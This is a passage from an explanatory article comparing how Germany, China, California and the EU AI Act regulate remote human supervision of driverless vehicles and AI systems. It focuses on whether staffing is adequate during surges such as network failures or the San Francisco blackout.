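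They still matter in a surge. When a vehicle stops this way, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay, and the vehicle's keeper must ensure that this happens. If a network failure stops 100 vehicles, supervisors must urgently contact the passengers of all 100 at once. The keeper must also record when supervisors approve manoeuvres and when they intervene, and give the data to the authorities if they need it. German regulators can therefore look for peaks in the supervisors' work, whereas American companies refused to give Senator Markey even an average.

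The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require trained safety staff to ride in highly automated vehicles that carry passengers or freight, but allow companies to monitor driverless taxis remotely. A mandatory safety standard for automated driving takes effect in China on 1 July 2027, according to Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*. If it keeps the June draft's requirement that cars cope by themselves when remote help fails, it will regulate how they wait safely.

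A fixed ratio of operators to vehicles would be easier to enforce. If a regulator required one remote operator for every three taxis, a company with 60 taxis would need 20 operators on duty, who would miss only 0.2% of requests even in the surge. But the company would still need 20 operators if coordination halved the number of requests, so it would have less reason to improve coordination. A fixed ratio also doesn't help when the taxis can't reach the operators.

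California lets companies decide how many remote assistance staff to have. The rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 require a company to describe how it assigns requests for remote assistance and how it calculates the number of staff it needs at a given time. The draft of the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirement to vehicles in commercial service. A company could meet it with a calculation based on an average day, unless the department asks about surges in requests.

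The state is stricter about emergencies. The final draft of the rules, which the California DMV (2026) published in January, required companies to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds whenever their vehicles were on public roads, and to tell their vehicles to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's request. The adopted rules keep both limits, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

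The 30-second limit in effect requires surge capacity, but only for the phone line. The two-minute limit covers only sending the instruction, which a car that is already stuck can't follow. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers told companies to avoid the area around a fire. Twenty-one minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold about a Waymo car blocking a street nearby, according to the SFMTA filing. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can also limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, so it could act if a company had too few staff for its vehicles.

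Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. The industry has written some guidance, including SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which covers how companies train and assess remote assistance workers.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, override it and resist the tendency to trust it too much. They point out that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending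 on the system.

| Rules | Everyday staffing | Surges |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Somebody must carry out the supervisor's duties, with no ratio in the act's sections on driverless vehicles | Vehicles must stop safely if they lose contact, and somebody must contact the passengers promptly |
| China | Safety staff on board, or remote monitoring for driverless taxis | Possibly the safety standard, from July 2027 |
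| California | The company explains how it sets the number | Time limits for emergency calls and for instructions to avoid an area |
| EU AI Act | Overseers must be able to understand and override the system | No specific requirement in Article 14 |

None of these rules requires a company to prove that it has enough people for its worst hour. In its February filing, San Francisco asked California's regulators for something close to that. It proposed that companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, update them as the fleets grow and test them in exercises with the emergency services.
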